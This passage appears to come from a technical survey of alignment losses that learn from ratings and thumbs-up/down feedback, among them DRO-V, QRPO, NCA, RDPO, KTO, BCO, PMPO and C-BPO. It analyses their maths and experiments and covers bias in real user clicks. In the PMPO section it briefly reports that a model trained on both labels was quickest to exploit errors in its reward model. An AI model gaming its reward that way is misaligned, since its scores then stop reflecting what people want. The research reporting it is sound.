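Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error in the policy's log-probabilities. The bound is proportional to the error in the value and to $1/\beta$, so a bad value estimate matters more when regularisation is weak. The bound is zero if the policy's distribution over responses matches the one in the log.

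### The DRO-V algorithm

DRO-V is the version with a value network. Each training step draws a batch of prompts, responses and ratings and updates both networks:

1. The value network moves $V_\varphi(x)$ towards $r-\hat r_\theta$, the part of the rating that the policy doesn't yet explain.
2. The policy makes a response more likely in proportion to $r-V_\varphi(x)$, minus a penalty on the square of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

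The algorithm needs no reward model and never samples from the policy. Richemond and colleagues divide the policy's gradient by $\beta$, which worked better in their runs. The penalty's coefficient should then be $\beta/2$. Their pseudocode uses 1/2, which is correct only at their default of $\beta=1$.

They also tested whether the policy and the value could share a network and whether each prompt needs its own value. The table gives percentage win rates against the SFT model for a 770-million-parameter model after 10,000 steps.

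| | One value per batch | One value per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | 57.6 | 55.5 |
| Separate networks | 72.1 | 76.6 |

With separate networks, giving each prompt its own value adds 4.5 points. Separating the networks matters far more, at 14.5 points or above.

Training a second network takes a lot of compute, so Richemond and colleagues also looked for a loss without one. For a fixed policy, the best $V(x)$ is the average of $r-\hat r_\theta$ over the logged responses to the prompt. Substituting this average turns the DRO loss into the variance of $r-\hat r_\theta$ within each prompt. This loss needs at least two responses per prompt, so it can't learn from unpaired ones. With exactly two, it compares the gap in reward with the gap in implicit reward, and it becomes IPO's loss if a preference replaces the reward gap. Richemond and colleagues instead tried the variance across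 a batch of different prompts. The resulting policy beat the SFT model but did worse than DRO-V. *ShiQ* (2025) uses a variance loss without a value network as its "DRO" baseline, so its comparison doesn't test DRO-V.

### DRO-V against KTO

Richemond and colleagues trained two sizes of instruction-tuned T5, an older Google model, on UltraFeedback's ratings, which they rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. PaLM 2, also from Google, judged the responses to five sets of 1,000 test prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent.

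| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against SFT | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| KTO against SFT | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4 | 57.5 |

The differences are too large to be judging noise, since the reported deviations are about one point. But DRO-V had several advantages in the comparison that have little to do with its loss.

The biggest difference is in the data. DRO-V was trained on the ratings themselves, whereas KTO was trained only on whether each rating was above the average of a batch of 32. This cutoff varies from batch to batch, which adds some noise to the labels. If ratings are normally distributed, about 6% of the labels differ from those a fixed cutoff at the overall mean would give. Training DRO-V on the same binary labels would have been a fairer test of the losses.

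Tuning is a smaller concern. Richemond and colleagues tried $\beta$ at 0.1, 1 and 5 for KTO, and its win rates against SFT on the smaller model were 63.5%, 61.9% and 67.5%. KTO did best at the largest value, so a still larger one might have done better. Richemond and colleagues describe DRO-V's setting of 1 as an untuned default, but they also report results for DRO-V at the same three values (70.5%, 78.9% and 76.6%), and 1 did best. Even DRO-V's worst result beat KTO's best, so the choice of $\beta$ within this range can't explain DRO-V's lead. They report varying the learning rate for DRO-V but not for KTO.

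Prompts could recur in the training data, so the value network could also average several ratings of responses to the same prompt, which it could not do in a log with only one response per prompt. For both methods, Richemond and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and kept the one with the highest win rate against SFT. This raises both methods' scores, and it helps the method that fluctuates more during training the most.

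In the design experiments, prompt-specific values seem to explain only part of DRO-V's lead over KTO. With a single value per batch and a quarter of the full training, DRO-V already won 72.1% of comparisons against SFT, while fully trained KTO won 67.5%. The rest of the lead may come from the finer ratings, the squared loss or an under-tuned KTO. The lead in win rate against SFT also shrank from 11.4 points on the smaller model to 3.3 on the larger one, where Richemond and colleagues reused the smaller model's values of $\beta$. They acknowledge that the study is limited in scale and in the number of tasks.

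### QRPO: a known partition function

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, keep DRO's regression but change the reward so that nobody has to learn $V(x)$. Their method, QRPO, replaces a response's reward with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, easy or hard. The partition function is then the same for all of them:

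$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so the optimal policy makes a response more likely only if it beats about 77% of the reference model's responses. However, quantiles discard the size of differences, so they still run from 0 to 1 when all the responses to a prompt are almost equally good.

Estimating $Z(x)$ from samples with the original rewards would be infeasible at such settings, because a few very good responses dominate the sum. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta=0.1$ it would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Quantiles are much easier to estimate, and the researchers used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt.

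QRPO needs a reward model or an automatic test to score those reference responses, because a user who rated one answer last month can't score them. With only one reference response, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high and 0 otherwise. This compares two responses to the same prompt, although the loss trains on only one of them. Matrenok and colleagues used a single reference response for their QRPO results on the Magpie-Air dataset and three on UltraFeedback.

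The QRPO paper compares QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which fits the difference in implicit reward between two responses to the difference in their rewards. Each method had the same tuning budget of 225 trained models, and one reward model supplied all the scores and preferences. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
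|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO was first or joint first everywhere, but its lead over SimPO was small except on Llama with UltraFeedback. There, its uncorrected win rate was 65.6%, which suggests its answers were long. On LeetCode problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO reached 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 22.3% for SimPO.

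These are the strongest results so far for a regression on single rated responses, and they come from much newer models than T5. They don't show which of QRPO, DRO and KTO is best, because Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO, which had no open implementation, and KTO, which had done worse than DPO and SimPO in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

### InfoNCA and NCA

InfoNCA extends DPO from pairs to rated lists. Chen and colleagues derive it from a guessing game. Someone draws one response from the optimal policy and $K-1$ from the reference model, shuffles them and shows their ratings. The probability that response $i$ came from the optimal policy is

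$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{r_j/\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the reward temperature. The partition function drops out because all $K$ responses share a prompt. The model makes its own guess from its implicit rewards, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^K w_i \log \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

For the wax responses A, B and C, rated 4, 3 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. At the start of training, the model's predicted weight for each is one third, so the loss raises the likelihood of A, lowers that of B slightly and lowers that of C strongly.

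As $\alpha$ tends to zero, all the weight goes to the highest-rated response. With two responses, the loss then becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$, which is the DPO loss. Like DPO, InfoNCA depends only on differences between implicit rewards, so even the best response can become less likely during training.

NCA fixes the level as well. Its guessing game concerns one response at a time and asks whether it came from the optimal policy or the reference model:

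$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^K \Big[w_i \log\sigma(\hat r_i) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big].$$

The first term pushes every response up in proportion to its weight, and the second pushes them all down equally. They balance at $\hat r_i=\log(K w_i)$. In the two-prompt example with $\alpha=\beta=1$, this gives 0.38 and −0.62 on both prompts, so NCA recovers the optimal implicit rewards themselves as well as the gap between them. But the theory behind NCA requires $\beta=1$, and Chen and colleagues' default is 0.01. With values other than 1, the implicit rewards that minimise the loss generally don't correspond to probabilities that sum to one.

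Each NCA term contains only one implicit reward, much like BCO's, but the loss is still unsuitable for unpaired feedback because the weight $w_i$ depends on the ratings of the other responses to the prompt. The tide question has only one response, so that response's weight is 1 whether its rating is 0 or 4. InfoNCA's loss on it is always zero, and NCA just keeps the response at its original probability.

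Fixing the level seems to help most where the preferred response is a correct answer. Chen and colleagues trained two models on pairs that included UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 24.5 after SFT, 25.5 with DPO and 35.7 with NCA. The larger Mixtral model scored 56.3 after SFT, 50.1 with DPO and 57.9 with NCA. Nearly all of NCA's ten-point lead over DPO on the smaller model came from three sets of school mathematics problems, and it did worse than DPO on one coding benchmark.

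### One pair, three pairs or all six

Because UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, Chen and colleagues could also measure what a developer loses by keeping only one pair. They used DPO to train Mistral-7B, after SFT, on the best response against one random other, on the best against each of the other three, and on all six possible pairs. GPT-4 scored the models' answers on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and people compared each model's MT-Bench answers with those of the DPO model trained on one pair per prompt.

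| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against one-pair DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.45 | 85.2 | – |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA, four responses | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA, four responses | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

Adding pairs to DPO had no consistent effect. Three pairs did worse than one on MT-Bench but better on the other two measures, and six pairs made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues argue that DPO makes poor use of the extra responses because combining pairs, unlike using their losses, is not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy. The human evaluation results are too noisy to separate most of these methods. The win rates are all multiples of 1/160, which is consistent with two verdicts on each of MT-Bench's 80 tasks and implies a standard error of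 about four percentage points. The one-pair model has the same name as a publicly released model, Zephyr-β, so its training settings may have differed from those of the other models.

A second experiment avoids that problem. Chen and colleagues kept the best response to each prompt and varied the number of others, with the same settings throughout. InfoNCA scored 7.38 on MT-Bench with two responses, 7.59 with three and 7.63 with four. On AlpacaEval it scored 90.7, 90.2 and 92.4. InfoNCA with two responses is practically DPO here, so the two extra responses added about 0.25 points on MT-Bench and 1.7 on AlpacaEval. NCA gained 0.2 and 0.4 points respectively.

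These gains probably don't come from the size of the rating differences. Chen and colleagues use a default temperature of 0.01 and ratings from 0 to 10. With unscaled ratings, a response half a point behind the best would get a weight of about $e^{-50}$. Even if the ratings were rescaled to between 0 and 1, a response one point behind on the original scale would get a weight of about $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%. InfoNCA would then treat the best response as right and all the others as equally wrong, just as DPO does. Chen and colleagues also found that performance depended less on $\alpha$ than on $\beta$. The experiment is therefore evidence that discarding responses hurts performance, but it provides little evidence about the effect of discarding the ratings.

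### Using the rating gap between two responses

A 2026 experiment tests the ratings more directly. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, keep one pair per prompt and add the gap $g$ between the two ratings to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\right)\right].$$

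A larger gap in ratings requires a larger lead in implicit reward. The constant $\beta_1$ sets how much weight the ratings get, with smaller values giving them more. At $\beta=\beta_1$, the setting in most of the paper's runs, "A over C" in the wax log needs a lead 3 points larger than "A over B" to reach the same loss.

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO came first in three of the six model-benchmark combinations and second or third in the others, and on average it beat DPO and SimPO. The comparison with SimPO may be unfair, because Viano and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for most methods and mention no exception for SimPO, which Meng and colleagues ran with $\beta$ at 2 or more.

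Bad ratings do limited damage if the developer doesn't trust them too much. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in up to 30% of the pairs, RDPO performed almost as before with $\beta_1=1/10$, but deteriorated quickly with $\beta_1=1/40$, which puts more trust in the ratings. A related loss, ML-RDPO, is the ordinary DPO loss plus a squared error between the lead and the rating gap. This extra term can be skipped when a rating is missing, and ML-RDPO beat DPO on Mistral-7B even when only half of the pairs had ratings.

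These losses still need two responses to the same prompt, and they use only the gap between the ratings, so they treat a pair rated 4 and 3 the same as a pair rated 1 and 0. Viano and colleagues argue that a model should imitate both responses in a good pair and forget both in a bad one, but they leave designing such a loss to future work. Under the usual objective, it would need an estimate of $V(x)$ as well as the ratings.

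## Unequal labels and different prompts

Splitting 1,000 preference pairs into single labelled responses gives 1,000 good labels and 1,000 bad ones, all attached to the same 1,000 prompts. In a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the numbers are unequal and the good and bad labels come from different prompts. Users may complain ten times as often as they praise, or the reverse, and they may praise the model's letters while complaining about its code. Developers can correct for unequal numbers by using one weight for good labels and another for bad ones. Different prompts are a bigger problem because a model can then predict many of the labels from the prompt alone, which lowers the loss of both KTO and BCO.

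### Weighting the scarcer label

Suppose a log contains 100 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down. At the start of training every example has the same weight in KTO's gradient, so the downward pushes outnumber the upward ones by ten to one. Ethayarajh and colleagues correct this with KTO's two weights, $\lambda_D$ for good examples and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones. With $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad examples, they recommend

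$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

For this log, a developer could set $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. This range comes from trial runs rather than theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues make an exception for tasks like preventing toxic output, where it may be better to give the bad examples more total weight than the good ones.

The weights also change how KTO treats a response that users disagree about. With equal weights, KTO raises the response's probability if more than half of users like it. Unequal weights move this cutoff to $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$, which is 9% for $\lambda_D=10$ and 6% for $\lambda_D=15$. Since 9% is also the share of thumbs-up in the whole log, $\lambda_D=10$ makes KTO favour any response that users like more often than average. That is sensible if satisfied users rarely click, but it also means that KTO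 can favour a response most users disliked.

To test KTO on unequal labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs into single responses and randomly discarded a growing share of the good ones before training Llama-7B. KTO still outperformed DPO when they discarded 90% of the good responses, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33.

This experiment simulates a log with unequal labels, and nine in ten of the bad responses no longer had a preferred counterpart in the data. It doesn't simulate a log with different prompts, because random discarding leaves the good examples spread over the same kinds of prompt as the bad ones, with no topic attracting a larger share of complaints than the others. The labels also came from comparisons, so a "bad" response was only worse than some other response. DPO was also a weak baseline here. In the same paper, the methods that Ethayarajh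 and colleagues tried before KTO, including DPO, gave almost no improvement over SFT on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

A later experiment suggests that weights can't fully make up for missing good examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a version of KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The experiment varied the ratio of good to bad examples while keeping their total weights equal. Removing examples of either kind lowered the win rate, but removing good ones lowered it much more.

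Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, had more success with only one good response for every hundred bad ones. Their method, PRO, subtracts the average label from every label. At this ratio, a good label then counts for +0.99 and a bad one for −0.01, so the good and bad totals balance automatically. They report that PRO did about as well on these labels as on balanced ones.

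Part of KTO's difficulty may be that weights balance the labels only on average. With a 1:10 log, a random batch of 32 examples, the size Ethayarajh and colleagues used, contains about three good examples, and only 5% of batches have none. At 1:100, 73% of batches have none, so most updates only make responses less likely, and an occasional update depends heavily on a single good example with a weight of 100.

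### How the prompt gives the label away

Suppose a balanced log has 200 records, half about writing and half about code. Users approved of 80 of the 100 writing answers and 20 of the 100 coding answers. Each answer came from the reference model and is 200 tokens long, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

Suppose training doesn't change the policy on writing prompts but lowers the log-probability of every logged coding answer by 27.7, which makes each token about 13% less likely. The implicit reward is then 0 for every writing answer and −2.77 for every coding answer. BCO's shift $\delta$ is halfway between them, at −1.39, so the classifier predicts approval with probability 0.8 for every writing answer and 0.2 for every coding answer. The average loss per record falls from 0.69 to 0.50.

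The policy has made the 20 approved coding answers exactly as unlikely as the 80 bad ones, so it hasn't learned which answers were good. The probability they lost has gone to other coding answers that nobody has judged, which may be worse. KTO has the same weakness. With its reference point at zero and both weights at 1, making all the logged coding answers less likely lowers the average loss from 0.50 towards 0.35.

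When pairs are split into separate examples, this shortcut gains nothing, since every prompt has one good and one bad label. DRO's value network could learn that coding answers tend to score low, but KTO and BCO can only fit a difference between topics by changing the policy.

### Matching the prompts

Jung and colleagues proposed a correction in the 2024 preprint of the BCO paper, which they called underlying distribution matching. BCO's loss bounds the DPO loss only if its good and bad terms average over the same prompts. Let $p_+(x)$ be the distribution of prompts among the thumbs-up records and $p_-(x)$ the distribution among the thumbs-down records. The bad term should be an average over $p_+$, but the available bad examples come from $p_-$. Importance weighting gets around this, by an identity that *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025)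 describes as a standard tool. For any function $f$ of the prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_-}\!\left[\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}\,f(x)\right] = \int \frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}\,f(x)\,p_-(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_+}[f(x)].$$

Multiplying the loss on each bad example by $p_+(x)/p_-(x)$ therefore gives the average that the bound requires:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\!\left[\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}\,\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r_\theta(x,y))\right].$$

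Nobody can compute the probability of a prompt among all possible prompts, but the weight needs only a ratio. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)} = \frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}.$$

The first factor is the odds that a response to this prompt gets a thumbs-up, which a classifier can estimate without seeing the response. Jung and colleagues turned each prompt into a vector with a frozen text-embedding model, then fitted eight logistic regressions to predict the label, each on a different split of the data. They assumed equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which makes the second factor 1. In a log with ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, the second factor is 10, so leaving it out would make every weight ten times too small.

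In the log of 200 records, the weights work out as follows.

| Topic | Good | Bad | Weight on each bad example | Bad, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Code | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |

After weighting, good and bad responses on each topic have equal total weight, and the prompt no longer helps to predict the label. An ideal classifier's score for a response would then not include the prompt's log-odds of approval, the term that distinguishes a real log from split pairs. Exact weights would therefore let BCO learn from a log much as it learns from split pairs.

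They can do this only if users have both praised and criticised answers to each kind of prompt. If every answer about tides got a thumbs-down, the tide questions have a weight of zero and don't affect training. If users approved of 99% of the answers to another kind of question, each complaint has a weight of 99, and a few mistaken clicks could have a large effect.

The correction also moves training away from the model's weak points. Code makes up half of the records but gets only a fifth of the weight after matching, and one complaint about code counts a sixteenth as much as one about writing. A developer reading this log would probably want to emphasise code instead. Weighting the good examples by $p_-(x)/p_+(x)$ would do that and match the prompts just as well, but it would rely on 20 good coding answers with a weight of 4 each.

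### The 2024 experiments

Jung and colleagues first controlled the mismatch by varying the share of UltraFeedback prompts that had both a good and a bad response, with some kinds of task appearing mostly as bad examples. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model that had already undergone SFT on UltraChat. On prompts from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, both KTO and BCO without matching did worse than the SFT model when only 25% of prompts had both labels. BCO with matching beat the SFT model at every setting.

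The results on ShareGPT, a set of conversations between users and ChatGPT, fit the theory less well. Matching helped there too, but most noticeably when many prompts had both labels. It should change little in that case, because the two prompt distributions are already similar and the weights should be near 1. Some of the pattern may be chance, since each test used 300 prompts per task, which gives a win rate a standard error of up to three percentage points.

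They then simulated a log from one deployed model. They kept only the UltraFeedback responses written by GPT-3.5-turbo, and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. This leaves one response per prompt and a label that doesn't depend on which response won, although GPT-4 saw three other responses when it gave the original scores. They didn't have to create the mismatch, because conversational prompts already had roughly equal numbers of good and bad labels, while FLAN and question-answering prompts had far fewer good ones. The table shows StableLM-2-1.6B's win rates against GPT-3.5-turbo's responses.

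| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| With the shift $\delta$ | 13.75% |
| With matching | 14.84% |
| With both (full BCO) | 16.16% |
| With both, one regression instead of eight | 14.60% |

Jung and colleagues describe the two parts as weak individually and much stronger together, but the gains simply add up. The shift alone adds 1.6 points and matching alone 2.7, while the two together add 4.0. Matching also depends on good estimates of the weights. With a single logistic regression it adds less than a point to the shift. (The text of the preprint gives 21.59% and 25.09% for the last two rows, which doesn't agree with its table.)

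Jung and colleagues repeated the simulation with responses from two sizes of Llama-2-chat and with a second base model. The gaps are small, but matching improved BCO in all six combinations, which is stronger evidence than any single gap. KTO failed to improve StableLM in two of the combinations, and they suggest that KTO may need a stronger base model to cope with mismatched prompts.

Two other weightings make it less clear why matching works. The first, the inverse weight on the good examples described above, gave the best result against Llama-2-7B-chat but did worse than no matching against GPT-3.5-turbo. The second used the entropy of the predicted label, which is highest for prompts that get praise and complaints equally often. In the log of 200 records, writing and code would have the same entropy, so this weight would not remove the shortcut at all. Yet it beat both KTO and unmatched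 BCO on all three sets of responses. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to prompts whose labels are nearly all alike, rather than from making the two distributions equal.

The published 2025 version of the BCO paper keeps the shift but omits matching. Its experiments use UltraFeedback, Capybara and HelpSteer2 with two responses to every prompt, so a mismatch has little chance to appear. Developers who choose BCO for a real log because of these results are relying on tests that lack the problem the preprint tried to solve.

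### Learning from one kind of label

Some logs contain only one label. A "report this answer" button, for example, collects only complaints. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for this case, called PMPO. Its target is the reference model's distribution restricted to good responses. If $b(x,y)$ is the probability that a response is bad, the target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(1-b(x,y))$.

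With only good examples, fitting the policy to this target amounts to SFT on the approved responses. The objective needs no penalty for drifting because log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so it is bounded above.

With bad examples only, the same target leads to a different objective. Multiplying out $1-b$ gives one term that imitates all of the reference model's responses and another that subtracts the bad ones. The first equals a KL penalty, apart from a constant. If $B(x)$ is the share of the reference model's responses to the prompt that are bad, the policy should maximise

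$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\,\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \frac{1}{B(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Without the penalty, the policy could keep improving this objective indefinitely by making the bad responses less likely, and nothing would determine which responses replace them. The penalty shifts the freed probability to the reference model's other responses.

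Suppose the reference model gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and users always reject the first. Then $B$ is 0.5 and the penalty's weight is 2. The best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which is the reference model with the bad response removed. With a weight of 4, the policy moves too little from the reference model and still gives the bad response a third of the probability. With a weight below 2, the objective has no maximum, and training keeps pushing the first response down even when its probability is almost zero. Below 1, training becomes unstable. If each response has its own adjustable score, the most likely remaining response gains fastest, and the policy collapses onto it.

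In PMPO, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace $1/B(x)$ with one constant for all prompts, although a prompt with few bad responses needs a stronger penalty than one with many. KTO and BCO also use a single number for a quantity that varies with the prompt. A log of complaints isn't enough to determine $B(x)$, because a response without a complaint isn't necessarily good.

Training KTO on bad labels alone wouldn't diverge in the same way, since its gradient fades once a response is very unlikely. But its KL estimate supplies no gradient, so nothing in the loss controls which responses gain the lost probability.

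Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO mostly on robots. In simulated control tasks, a learned value function labelled the best two of four actions good and the other two bad. Training on bad actions alone worked if the penalty's weight was above 1, but could quickly collapse without the penalty. The weight made little difference to training on good actions alone.

The test closest to an unpaired log used a robot arm that stacks objects, with one labelled action per situation. The policy could imitate all 140,000 recorded attempts, good and bad. A value function supplied labels for the first 40,000. The table gives the average reward.

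| Training data | Reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all attempts | 24 |
| Good labels only | 27 |
| Imitation and good labels | 26 |
| Imitation and bad labels | 77 |
| Imitation and both labels | 93 |

Bad labels helped far more than good ones because the recordings contained many failures for the model to unlearn and few labelled successes for it to copy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make this effect strong and that the effect might be weaker in more natural settings.

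Their language experiment was further from real feedback. Gemma 2B wrote four responses to each of 500,000 prompts, and a reward model labelled the top two good and the bottom two bad. Training on either label alone raised the reward, and using both raised it faster. The model trained on both was also the quickest to exploit errors in the reward model, and its win rate according to GPT-4 dropped partway through training. Training on bad labels alone again required a penalty weight above 1. Ranking made exactly half of the responses to every prompt bad, so the correct weight was always 2, the value Abdolmaleki and colleagues used by default. The correct weight would not be constant in a log of complaints.

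The penalty also needs a good estimate of the KL divergence, a requirement that Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe as a limitation of the method. For language models, they compute the divergence exactly at each token from the two models' full next-token distributions.

### Other users' texts as imperfect negatives

C-BPO starts with only good examples and takes its bad ones from elsewhere. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to write like a particular person, so they treated that person's past texts as thumbs-up and other people's texts as thumbs-down. The thumbs-down labels are often wrong. Other people's headlines, for example, are also short and grammatical, so training against them teaches the model to avoid qualities that all good headlines share.

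Their correction comes from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on examples of one class and a mixture of both. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the other users' texts would have suited the target user as well. The loss from calling all of these texts bad is then partly a loss from calling good texts bad, and the target user's own texts provide an estimate of that part. Let $\ell_+$ be BCO's loss for labelling a text good and $\ell_-$ its loss for labelling the text bad. C-BPO minimises

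$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}[\ell_+] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell_-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}[\ell_-]\Big).$$

The maximum keeps the corrected term from going below zero, which could otherwise happen when a flexible model overfits. Ma and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ from embeddings of the users' histories.

The C-BPO experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct on five writing tasks. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote.

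| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic posts | News headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO do worse than plain imitation on all five tasks, so using the bad labels without correction does more harm than good. C-BPO beats imitation on every task. When Ma and colleagues chose other users whose histories resembled the target user's, KTO and BCO got worse and C-BPO needed a larger $\alpha$, as the theory predicts.

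Unequal numbers matter here too, since texts by other people always outnumber the user's own. When the target user had a short history, using 1.5 texts by others for each of the user's own worked less well than using equal numbers. Ma and colleagues keep a separate moving average of each group's rewards, and without these the 1.5 ratio could do worse than plain imitation. They argue that the larger group would otherwise pull BCO's shift towards its own average. But the shift is the midpoint of the two group averages, which doesn't depend on the size of either group, so the moving averages probably help by reducing noise in small batches.

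C-BPO's subtraction could also apply to a log in which users either click thumbs-up or do nothing. The unclicked responses would be the mixture, and $\alpha$ would have to be the share of them that users liked. Ma and colleagues didn't test this. Their correction doesn't prevent the prompt shortcut. If one user asks for film reviews and the others for reviews of kitchen equipment, the model can separate the two groups by subject without learning anything about that user's style.

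## Feedback from real users

Most experiments on binary labels convert a judge's ratings into thumbs up or thumbs down, as Jung and colleagues did with GPT-4's helpfulness scores. The judge rates every response, applies much the same standard to each and has no stake in the answer. Real users rate very few responses, and they sometimes click for reasons other than the quality of the answer.

### Few users respond, and not at random

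Cider Chat, a coding assistant, has thumbs buttons for every response, but users clicked them on only about 0.6% of turns, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of responses from Meta's chatbot get a Love Reaction, a heart that users can put on a response. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems, with users responding 10 to 30 times as often on some topics as on others.

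A low rate alone isn't a serious problem, because a popular product can collect a large log anyway. The trouble is that the clicks are a biased sample. Suppose 62.5% of responses satisfy their users, but dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to click. Then only 14% of the clicks are thumbs-up. In general, for response $y$ to prompt $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{up}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{down}\mid x,y)} = \frac{P(\text{liked}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{disliked}\mid x,y)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{click}\mid \text{liked},x,y)}{P(\text{click}\mid \text{disliked},x,y)}.$$

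If the last factor is the same everywhere, a developer can undo it by giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down different weights. If it varies only with the prompt, matching the prompts of good and bad examples removes it. But it can also vary between two responses to the same prompt, as in this invented example:

| | Accurate but dry answer | Warm but vaguer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it | 80% | 60% |
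| Satisfied users who click | 1% | 4% |
| Dissatisfied users who click | 2% | 2% |
| Thumbs-up per 10,000 users | 80 | 240 |
| Thumbs-down per 10,000 users | 40 | 80 |
| Share of clicks that are thumbs-up | 67% | 75% |

Every click reflects the user's real opinion, but the labels favour the answer that fewer users like. No correction that depends only on the prompt can fix this, and neither can DRO's value network, which takes only the prompt as input.

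### What a click means

Some complaints are about the user's own needs. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected critical remarks from real conversations and used a model to classify whether each would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, so a thumbs-down from that user would count against a good recipe.

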